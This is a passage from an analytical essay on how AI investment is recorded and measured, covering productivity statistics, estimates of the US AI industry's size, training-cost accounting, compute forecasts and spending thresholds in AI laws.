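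Share prices would be a very poor guide to an AI lab's hidden investment today. Anthropic's valuation rose by $585bn between February and May 2026, and it spent $8.9bn on computing in the first half of the year. Even after subtracting any new money it raised, this method would give a figure many times the lab's total spending.

### The slowdown after 2004

Economists have tested claims of mismeasurement before. US output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, while smartphones and social networks spread everywhere. Some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, which appeared in a journal the next year, calculated that output in 2015 would have been $2.7tn higher without the slowdown, or $8,400 for every American.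 He then looked for that much missing output in four places:

- Dozens of countries slowed down, and those where information technology was a bigger part of the economy didn't slow down more.
- The highest estimate of the unpriced benefits that consumers get from the internet came to less than a third of the $2.7tn.
- To account for the whole sum, the industries that make and service digital technology would have needed to raise their output per worker by 363% in eleven years.
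- Measured national income had exceeded measured output, as it would if companies were paying people to make free products. But the difference first appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from profits rather than wages.

David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by correcting the price indices for computers and related equipment. The indices also had errors before 2004, when the US made more of its own hardware. Correcting them raised measured growth by more in the boom years than in the slow years, which made the slowdown larger.

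These tests mostly concern free services and faulty price indices, and the J-curve concerns unrecorded investment. Syverson is also one of the economists behind the J-curve, and the 2018 paper applies the same test to its own correction:

| Yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 |
| Corrected for unrecorded investment | 2.53% | 0.85% | 1.68 |

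The correction more than doubles growth in the later period, but it adds even more to growth in the earlier period. Unrecorded investment could therefore make measured productivity far too low without explaining why its growth fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed the same multiplier in every year. A multiplier that had risen since 2004 would explain some of the slowdown, but they offered no evidence of such a rise.

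AI investment was too small at the time to matter for this debate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited an estimate that companies invested $26bn to $39bn in AI in 2016. Companies would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each of those dollars to account for the 2017 shortfall in GDP growth alone, and AI spending in earlier years was much lower.

### Whether AI adoption follows the curve

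The most direct evidence comes from US factories. Plants that started using AI in production generally became less productive and less profitable at first, and the declines were largest at older plants. The surviving plants that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than other plants.

This looks like a J-curve, but leaving out the plants that closed makes the later gains look better than the average adopter could expect. About a third of the losses at older plants came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. Those losses are damage rather than investment, so they needn't lead to a recovery.

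Industry-level evidence points the other way. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of BEA ranked US industries by how widely businesses used AI in 2022, then compared the top quarter with the rest, before and after 2021. In the AI-intensive industries, total factor productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster than the earlier pattern would predict. Output per hour grew about one point faster, though this result was statistically weaker. The productivity results were less robust when they ranked industries by AI use in 2018 instead.

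If AI adoption were causing the early part of a J-curve, these industries should have shown lower measured growth, but they showed higher growth. However, the gain seems too large for AI to explain. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a Census Bureau survey quoted by New Space Economy, a news site, found that 3.9% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services a year later. The industries that adopted AI early may have recovered from the pandemic differently. Some of them also write a lot of software, which statisticians already count as investment, so a hidden dip would be smaller there.

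*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) makes the same comparison for prices. It finds that price growth was about 2.3 percentage points a year lower in AI-intensive industries, and that labour costs accounted for about half of the difference. The same doubts about timing apply.

Just over 21% of US businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a July 2026 BEA paper. The report adds that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. Because so many businesses have yet to reorganise around AI, unrecorded investment is probably growing faster than the economy, and measured productivity growth is probably a little too low. No official survey measures how much US companies spend on retraining and reorganising around AI, but if that spending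 rose by $150bn in one year, measured GDP growth would be about half a percentage point too low that year, before allowing for returns on earlier efforts.

### Pricing a product that keeps improving

To correct for falling prices, statisticians divide spending by a quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a fixed level of performance. The result shows growth in real output. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 for AI summaries of 1,000 contracts. A year later, summaries of the same quality cost six cents each, and the firm spends another $1,000. It now gets about 16,700 summaries, so real output has grown almost seventeenfold while spending has stayed the same.

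Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada did this for the whole US AI industry. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though not on this research. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, had no complete record of sales, so they worked up from electricity:

1. From projections of the electricity that AI data centres use, and the power that each type of chip draws, they estimated how many hours chips of each type ran.
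2. They multiplied those hours by the cheapest hourly rental price for each chip, as if every company rented its chips. This gave total spending on AI computing.
3. They assumed that half the computing went on inference and half on research and training, because there is hardly any data on the split.
4. They divided each half by its own quality-adjusted price.

Inference prices came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Korinek and McKelvey sorted models into tiers by performance and tracked the lowest price in each tier monthly. New tiers joined the index a month after they appeared, so that launches didn't distort it. The price per token fell by about 97% a year. Models' answers to benchmark questions also grew 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell by less, about 94%. For training, they used an estimate that the computing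 needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year.

| US AI industry | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing, $ billion | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| Growth in spending | – | 145% | 142% |
| Capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in capacity | – | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

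Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar, a gain of about 30% a year. Quality-adjusted output grew much faster still, with inference output rising about 39-fold a year and training output almost ninefold.

To put a size on the industry, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all of it sits on an island that trades with everyone else. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports:

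| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training compute, counted as investment in models | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Staff who build and run the services | −11.0 |
| Data centre staff | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The $250bn total is about 0.8% of US GDP, roughly equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Some commentary has treated the full amount as spending on computing, but that spending was $219bn.

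Several of these lines are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The services line assumes that companies charge one and a half times their computing costs, a gross margin of a third. That is close to OpenAI's 30% margin in 2025, but Anthropic's was about 85% in the first half of 2026, so the same assumption would badly understate the industry's revenue this year.

The training line looks too high. OpenAI spent about $15bn on research in 2025, including staff, and Anthropic spent about $4bn on research compute, so Google, Meta and other companies would have to account for the remaining $90bn. Some of the computing that Korinek and McKelvey assign to training probably does other work, such as ranking advertisements. But the line leaves out researchers' pay, which the national accounts include.

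Korinek and McKelvey checked their spending estimate against worldwide chip sales. After allowing for geography, the two methods give broadly similar levels of spending but different growth rates. Chip sales imply that global spending grew by 291% in 2024, twice the US rate, and by 166% in 2025.

### What 2,000% growth measures

Korinek and McKelvey also express the island's output in 2023 prices. It rises from $42bn in 2023 to $31.2tn in 2025, about as much as the whole US economy produced that year. Nobody would have bought nearly that much AI at 2023 prices. The figure is correctly calculated from the price index, but it can't measure how much better off people were.

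Almost all of the growth comes from the price index. Inference spending grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, and the rest depends on how fast the price is assumed to have fallen:

| Assumed yearly fall in the quality-adjusted price | Growth in real inference output, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 94%, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate | 39-fold |
| 80% | 12-fold |
| 50% | 5-fold |
| 25%, already very fast by the standards of official statistics | 3-fold |
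| No fall | 2.4-fold |

Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary if their adjustment were somewhat too large. The table supports this, but it also implies that the 2,000% figure is much less certain than the 142% growth in spending or the 214% growth in capacity.

A 94% fall may be too steep for this purpose. The index follows the cheapest model in each tier, but many customers pay more for a supplier they trust. Prices fall fastest for abilities that have become ordinary, while customers often switch to the newest model, whose price has fallen much less. Korinek and McKelvey add that people use powerful models for simple tasks, where the extra ability is wasted. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out that adjusting for quality measures what companies supply, not how much buyers value it. For example, someone translating a menu gains nothing from a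 model that can also prove theorems.

Estimates of output based on electricity also measure capacity rather than use. They include free services, which sales figures miss, but they count a chip that produces unread text the same as one that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of the paper, recommends treating growth of 2,000% or more as a signal of productive capacity rather than as growth in GDP or welfare, and that seems right.

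A price index that showed AI prices falling faster would raise official real GDP by less than it raised AI companies' real output, because businesses buy much of that output as an input. Suppose a bank spends $1m on AI in each of two years while the quality-adjusted price falls by 94%. The AI company's real output rises about seventeenfold, but so does the bank's real AI input. The bank serves its customers as before, so real GDP doesn't change. The index only shifts measured productivity growth from the bank to the AI company.

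The index affects GDP when AI counts towards it directly, and its effect on investment could be noticeable. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, training compute rose from $45bn in 2024 to $110bn in 2025. That would add about 0.2 percentage points to US GDP growth without a price adjustment, and about 0.8 with theirs, using the kind of averaging formula that BEA uses. They calculate that GDP growth would have been four percentage points higher in 2025 if every quality improvement had passed straight through to the goods and services people finally buy. They call this an upper bound, and it exceeds the economy's average growth over the first three quarters of that year.

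Semiconductors followed the same pattern for decades. Chips improved enormously, but their share of GDP stayed modest because each generation offered the same performance at a much lower price. Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasurement didn't explain the productivity slowdown after 2004, and they don't claim that AI is distorting headline GDP much today. They expect this to change. Better chips and free websites helped people do more, so the gains were limited by the human activity they supported, whereas AI might replace the people. AI would then be priced against wages rather than against last year's model, and its price might stop falling so fast. More of the growth in capacity would then show up in GDP. This argument depends on how far AI replaces workers, which their estimates can't show.

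### The case for a satellite account

In the policy paper *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge statistical agencies to start building satellite accounts for AI now. Their best argument for starting now is that national accounts took decades to treat research as investment after economists first proposed it. They also point out that a government can't estimate what a tax on AI computing would raise without knowing how much computing there is.

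The tax argument needs only the dollar and chip figures, not a quality-adjusted index, and those figures are the parts of their work that an agency could adopt most safely. An agency could also fill the biggest gaps in them by asking companies how they divide computing between research and customers, and what margins they earn. The real output index is better suited to a supplementary table that shows a range, as the review proposes.

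Timeliness would matter more than usual for an AI account. A one-year lag would be acceptable for a slow-growing industry, but AI computing spending was almost six times as high in 2025 as in 2023. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, an article by BEA economists for SUERF, a European network of financial researchers, cites BEA's accounts for the digital economy (10.0% of GDP in 2022) and the marine economy (1.8%). The most recent estimates listed on BEA's *Digital Economy* page cover 2017 to 2022 and date from December 2023.

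BEA (2026) announced in June that it would release experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy by the end of the year, covering data centre construction, the development of algorithms and energy use, among other things. These are all part of producing AI, so the hospital's $4m of training and new procedures would still be missing. Brookings' *Counting AI* goes further by proposing accounts that separately identify AI-related capital and the movement of workers, along with an index that combines surveys with usage data from AI companies. Usage data could show which industries are adopting AI, but statisticians would still have to ask businesses what they spend on adapting to it.

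## Using investment figures to forecast AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress can't wait for a satellite account, so they mostly work from what labs and their suppliers disclose. Money enters their forecasts in four ways:

- Spending divided by the price of computing gives the amount of computing a lab can use.
- A ceiling on what the world can spend limits how long that computing can keep growing.
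- Revenue, profit and loans show whether investors are likely to go on paying.
- Official productivity figures influence how much growth economists expect from AI.

### From dollars to computing

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the last figure into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from about 400,000 at the end of 2024. As a check, it suggests dividing the $16bn that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible prices per chip-hour, which gives a broadly similar answer.

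The check can also be run in reverse to estimate the price of compute. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100s, or 7.9bn chip-hours over the year. The $16bn bill then comes to about $2 per chip-hour, within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu used to price final training runs.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, builds a full forecast on this kind of conversion:

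1. Investment buys computing. An H100 costs about $30,000 and can do about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year.
2. Better software gets more out of each operation. Multiplying operations by software efficiency gives "effective compute".
3. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them.
4. Automation raises economic output, and the economy puts part of the extra output into more computing and research.

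If H is the number of operations a year that a dollar buys and S is software efficiency, a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S). Research spending raises both H and S. Hardware improvements help only new purchases, but software improvements also help every chip already installed.

The starting figure for investment has to be what companies pay for chips, not the depreciation they charge against profit. The imaginary cloud company bought $18bn of servers and depreciated them by $3bn a year, so a forecast that used the $3bn would start with a sixth of the right amount of computing. The conversion rate in step 1 also overstates how much computing a dollar buys in a large cluster, which needs networking, cooling and power as well as chips. In *GATE*, the cost per unit rises as the world buys more chips, because the supply chain can't expand immediately.

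In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest by weighing present consumption against future consumption. Reported profit plays no part in that choice, so it makes no difference whether labs expense their training. Real investors may react to a reported loss, and the model can't be used to predict the effects if they do.

*GATE* also counts inference spending, because a model can do harder tasks if it works on them for longer. Existing evidence suggests that, within limits, 10 to 100 times more inference compute can substitute for about 10 times more training compute. A forecaster who looks only at training budgets will miss some of the progress that comes from inference spending, which labs record as cost of revenue.

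The price of computing can introduce more error into a forecast than the spending figure. OpenAI has committed about $50bn for computing in 2026, roughly 3.1 times its 2025 bill. By May 2026, prices per chip-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI paid 30% more for every hour on the same chips, it would get only 2.4 times as much computing. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, and at that rate OpenAI would get 4.7 times as much. Forecasts of its power capacity suggest about four times as much. Long-term contracts presumably shield OpenAI from much of the price rise, so the higher end seems more likely.

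### How long the spending can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, they start from 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. They would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as the world's total.

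For AI compute to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to raise its capital expenditure about 2.7-fold annually, even with chips improving by 49% a year. Annual spending was approaching $1tn in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Two years of growth at that pace would take it to about 7%. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop when spending reaches its limit, because a flat budget still adds chips every year.

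The trend towards that ceiling comes directly from company accounts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770bn in 2026 and over $1tn in 2027. In February, the same method forecast $155.1bn for the first quarter, close to the $156.1bn the companies recorded. But this tests only whether recorded capital expenditure follows its own trend. If the companies moved more of their data centres into operating leases, recorded spending could slow while computing capacity kept growing.

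So far these gaps are small. Microsoft's reclassified leases took about $15bn out of the 2026 total, and the financing vehicles for two Meta projects keep another $32.8bn out of Meta's figures over several years. Even if all of that belonged to 2026, the total for the four largest spenders would be less than 7% too low. With spending growing by about 70% a year, the industry would reach any given ceiling about six weeks earlier than a forecast based on the recorded figures.

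Companies also need the cash to invest. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, lease or use savings.

### Whether investors will keep paying

Labs' revenue and profit are the usual evidence on whether financing will limit AI compute. Anthropic is a good test because in November 2025 it announced a $50bn building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9bn a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50bn of loans behind the programme. Investors committed $34.5bn to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. They lent another $15.2bn to build five data centres.

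The lenders relied more on contracts than on Anthropic's profits. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, the lenders can claim them. Broadcom, the supplier, has also promised to cover losses on $30bn of the debt, and Google gives similar support to the data centre loans. The remaining $4.5bn of the chip loan has no guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Some of the gap is because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last, so it overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee.

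Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. Much of the money arrived before Anthropic's revenue took off, which supports this conclusion. Anthropic also sold $81.3bn of shares after reporting an operating loss. Both facts suggest that reported losses do little to stop a lab investing while its revenue is growing fast. A slowdown in revenue growth would test this more severely, and Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited debt.

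Revenue forecasts also have weaknesses. Epoch AI found that since each lab reached $1bn a year in revenue, Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If those rates continued, Anthropic could take the lead by mid-2026. Epoch AI called this extrapolation aggressive and noted that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year. At these growth rates, it hardly matters whether a forecast uses run-rate or recorded revenue. Anthropic's October run rate was 18% higher than its annualised third-quarter revenue, a difference equal to about a month of growth.

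### What economists expect from AI

Economists who forecast the effect of AI on growth often start from total factor productivity. For example, Highfill and Samuels found a gain of about two percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries. If those industries produced 30% of US output, an economist could take this as an extra 0.6 points a year for the whole economy.

The productivity J-curve could cause an error of about that size if companies' unrecorded spending on adopting AI rose quickly. The baseline is also uncertain, because ten years of productivity growth would add 4% to output at the measured rate for 2005 to 2017, but 9% at the rate corrected for unrecorded investment. *GATE* avoids the problem by leaving out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, so it is unsuitable for forecasting total growth while AI's effect is still small.

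### Two ways to price a training run

To extrapolate training costs, forecasters first have to estimate what past training runs cost. The 2024 study *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, used two main methods to estimate the cost of training models released up to the end of 2023.

One method spreads the cost of the chips over their use. It estimates what the hardware was worth when training began, then charges the run for the value lost while it lasted:

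Cost per chip = value at the start × (hours used ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.32 comes from assuming that hardware gets 38% more powerful per dollar each year, so older chips lose value at a matching rate. The study then adds the cost of electricity. The other method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company.

Suppose a lab buys 10,000 chips for $500m, including servers and networking, and immediately uses them all for a 100-day run. That takes 24 million chip-hours. With electricity at 9% of the total, the average in the study, and a rental price of $4 an hour, the same run has several possible costs:

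| How the lab's run is priced | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Full purchase price of the hardware | 500 |
| Cloud rental | 96 |
| Value lost during the run, plus electricity | 49 |
| The same, with chips improving by 49% a year | 59 |
| Six-year depreciation in equal instalments, plus electricity | 27 |

In the study, rental costs were on average about twice the cost of hardware and electricity. Rental prices also cover the cloud company's buildings, staff, idle machines and profit. Cottier and colleagues think public prices overstate what leading labs pay, because these labs either own their chips or negotiate private deals. But their preferred method leaves out data centre buildings and the interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware, so its estimates are probably too low. The true cost for a lab that rents is likely to be between the two estimates.

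The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800m to buy, but the training run used up only about $40m of hardware value and electricity. The purchase price is the right figure for judging who can afford to enter the business, but estimates of how much a model has to earn should use the $40m.

The growth rate of costs hardly depends on the accounting method. Costs rose 2.4-fold a year when the study spread the cost of the chips over time, and 2.5-fold at either rental or purchase prices. All three 90% confidence intervals run from about 2.0 to 3.0. Leaving out Google's own chips, whose cost the study had to estimate, made a bigger difference, raising the first estimate from 2.4-fold to about 3.0-fold a year.

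The forecast date of the first billion-dollar training run does depend on the accounting method. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If it cost $40m, that run would come towards the end of 2026, which is how the study reached its forecast of 2027. If GPT-4's rental cost was twice as high, as it was for the average model, the date would be late 2025. Counting the hardware at its purchase price gives mid-2023.

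Newer estimates show faster growth. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold. These figures are consistent, since spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar buys 5.2 times as much compute. The compute figure covers language models since 2020, whereas Cottier and colleagues included image generators and game-playing systems from 2016 onwards, which probably explains much of the difference in growth rates. That difference matters more than the costing method. A hundredfold rise in cost takes 5.3 years at 2.4-fold annual growth and 3.7 years at 3.5-fold.

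### How far an accounting error moves a forecast

If spending is now S and grows by a factor of G every year, it reaches a target T after ln(T/S) ÷ ln(G) years. Suppose the recorded figure is too low by a constant factor of x. The forecaster starts from S/x, and the forecast date comes out late by

ln(x) ÷ ln(G)

A figure that is too high makes the date earlier by the same amount. If spending triples every year, a twofold error shifts the date by 0.69 ÷ 1.10, or 0.63 years. The table applies the formula to the error sizes discussed so far.

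| Size of the error | Spending grows 1.7-fold a year | Threefold | Fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, as in an early estimate of Anthropic's 2025 compute bill | 0.15 years | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Twofold, as between the two costing methods | 1.3 years | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Tenfold, as when a final run takes a tenth of research compute | 4.3 years | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Twentyfold, as between buying and using GPT-4's hardware | 5.6 years | 2.7 | 2.2 |

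Accounting errors matter less when growth is fast. In an extreme case, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. It values that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are higher than OpenAI's own costs. Even if the cost were only half the price, correcting the error would shift the trend by about one month.

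If investment figures are all wrong by the same factor, the error doesn't affect a forecast of how long spending will take to reach a multiple of its present level, because the starting point and the target are both wrong by that factor. The error does matter when the target doesn't come from those figures, for example when it is a number of operations or a round sum in dollars.

An error that changes over time causes more trouble because it distorts the growth rate. Suppose a lab's true spending triples each year, but the share it records as compute expense falls from 80% to 60% over two years. True spending grows ninefold, while recorded spending grows by 9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 6.75-fold, which is 2.60-fold a year. A forecaster who extends this rate expects a hundredfold rise in spending to take 4.8 years, when it would take 4.2 at the true rate.

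Anthropic's plan to buy some of its own chips could cause this kind of drift in its compute expense, and capitalising final training runs would cause it in R&D expense. The bias can also go the other way. If the recorded share rose from 60% to 80%, growth would appear to be 3.46-fold a year and the hundredfold rise to take only 3.7 years.

The error is smaller when the forecaster measures growth over a longer period. If the fall from 80% to 60% took six years rather than two, measured growth would be 2.86-fold a year and the hundredfold rise would seem to take 4.4 years, only about two months too long. A change in accounting therefore distorts a trend fitted to two or three years of a lab's accounts much more than one that goes back to 2016.

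### Which forecasts depend most on the accounts

| What the forecast uses | How accounting can affect it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests of what models can do | No route | None |
| Chips and electricity | Some chip counts start from suppliers' financial reports | Small |
| Compute spending divided by a price | Purchased chips, or research recorded under another heading | Usually weeks to months |
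| Capital expenditure | Leases, financing vehicles | Weeks so far, more if growth slows |
| Reported profit | Expensing or capitalising training | Can turn a loss into a profit |
| Total factor productivity | Unrecorded investment | Can double measured growth, or halve it |

Forecasts that use reported profit are the most fragile, because they often depend on whether that profit is positive or negative. A forecaster who assumed that only profitable labs can keep tripling their budgets would reach opposite conclusions about the imaginary lab depending on whether it capitalised its training costs.

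Counting chips avoids most of these problems but isn't precise. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had access to between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because, as with spending, outsiders don't know how much of Google's total goes to DeepMind. Measuring in H100-equivalents can also mislead. Epoch AI found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

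Direct tests of ability don't depend on accounting, but they have their own faults. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another of its measures, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may not suit recent training methods. The evaluation group METR warns in a November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

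None of the forecasting work cited so far directly tests whether accounting choices have biased AI forecasts, so the sizes worked out above are inferences from arithmetic. The closest to a test is Cottier and colleagues' comparison of costing methods, in which the choice of method changed the estimated level of costs a lot but the growth rate hardly at all. Someone could run a direct test by rerunning forecasts based on press reports about Anthropic, using the figures it later filed instead, and comparing the dates. The 8% error in its 2025 compute bill would have moved a forecast by about three weeks.

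### Larger errors from other sources

Uncertainty about software efficiency alone can produce an error as large as a typical accounting mistake. *GATE* cites studies in which the computing needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute therefore grows between 8.4-fold and 12.6-fold a year. A thousandfold rise would take 3.2 years at the lower rate and 2.7 at the higher, a difference of half a year.

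Some of this uncertainty comes from how researchers measure efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of publicly known methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. Cost estimates, including those of Cottier and colleagues, often leave out data, so a forecast based only on compute spending can miss a major source of progress.

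Small experiments may understate how much a new design improves efficiency at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A forecaster who measured it only on small models would miss nearly all of the gain, while one who measured it only on the largest models would credit software with a gain that also required more compute.

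In November 2026, METR found a much larger break in a trend. OpenAI had published figures showing how well 13 of its models predicted unseen text from its own code after pretraining, the first main stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, goes down as prediction improves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times faster. After one year at the new rate, a forecast that extended the old trend would be off by about six years, compared with 0.63 years for a twofold error in spending.

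The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation for it, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a backlog of compute at the same time. If so, the steep trend is partly catch-up, and forecasters shouldn't extend it for long. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

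The data has weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The sample of unseen code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time, and points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

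OpenAI's record shows that spending and this measure can be only loosely related. Its computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Yet GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was little better at predicting text after pretraining than GPT-4, released in March 2023. Much of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A forecaster with perfect figures for OpenAI's spending would still have expected far too much improvement in pretraining before 2026, and probably too little afterwards.

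Investment figures remain useful for explaining an acceleration once it has happened. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing. Counting that computing separately brings AI's share below half. The argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

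labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Anthropic's research compute cost between $4.5bn and $6.5bn in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts, up from roughly $1.3bn a year earlier. If prices were steady, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.7- to 2.0-fold from the extra computing alone, based on this 3.4- to 4.9-fold growth. Uncertainty about how Anthropic classifies its computing therefore has a fairly small effect, and the exponent matters more. If research compute grew fourfold, the speed-up would be 1.5-fold with an exponent of 0.3 and 2.3-fold with an exponent of 0.6. The right exponent can't be determined from any company's accounts.

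## Using investment figures in regulation and monitoring

Misjudging a lab's spending by a factor of two shifts a forecast date by several months. When a law uses spending as a threshold, the same error can determine whether a developer has any duties under it. Lawmakers have tried setting thresholds based on training spending, company revenue and computing operations.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Threshold |
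|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100m to train |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Legislators amended it before it took effect | Much the same test for models, plus $100m of total compute cost for developers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500m |
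| New York's RAISE Act, current version | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Extra duties for general-purpose models over 10²⁵ operations |

An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The California and New York laws no longer use training cost. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish reports on its models and tell New York State about critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500m of revenue must also register and publish a safety framework.

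### Money spent on training

Both bills with a cost threshold specified how to price training. Under SB 1047, a developer would have used the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The first RAISE Act used a similar price and counted only the final training run. Neither calculation used the lab's own accounts, so it made no difference whether the lab rented or owned its chips, or expensed or capitalised the cost.

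Suppose instead that a law applied to any developer that spent more than $100m "on training", without defining the phrase. The imaginary lab spent $1bn on training in its first year and $9bn in its third. The table assumes that both budgets had the same proportions. It shows the cost of compute both as rent and as depreciation on identical servers owned by the lab, which was half the rent.

| What counts as training, $ million | Year 1, rental price | Year 1, depreciation | Year 3, rental price | Year 3, depreciation |
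|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run's compute | 167 | 83 | 1,500 | 750 |
| All research compute | 667 | 333 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Research compute, staff and data | 1,000 | 667 | 9,000 | 6,000 |

Only one of the twelve figures is below $100m, and by the third year the lab is far above that threshold under every definition. The wording of the definition therefore matters little for the largest developers, but it does matter for labs approaching the threshold. The broadest definition gives twelve times the cost of the narrowest, and a lab that triples its spending every year takes about 2.3 years to grow that much.

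Z.ai and MiniMax each spent more than $100m on research compute in the part of 2025 covered by their listing documents. If Epoch AI's estimates of the share spent on final training runs are right, those runs cost about $23m at Z.ai and $32m at MiniMax. A $100m threshold would have covered the two companies only if it counted experiments as well as final runs.

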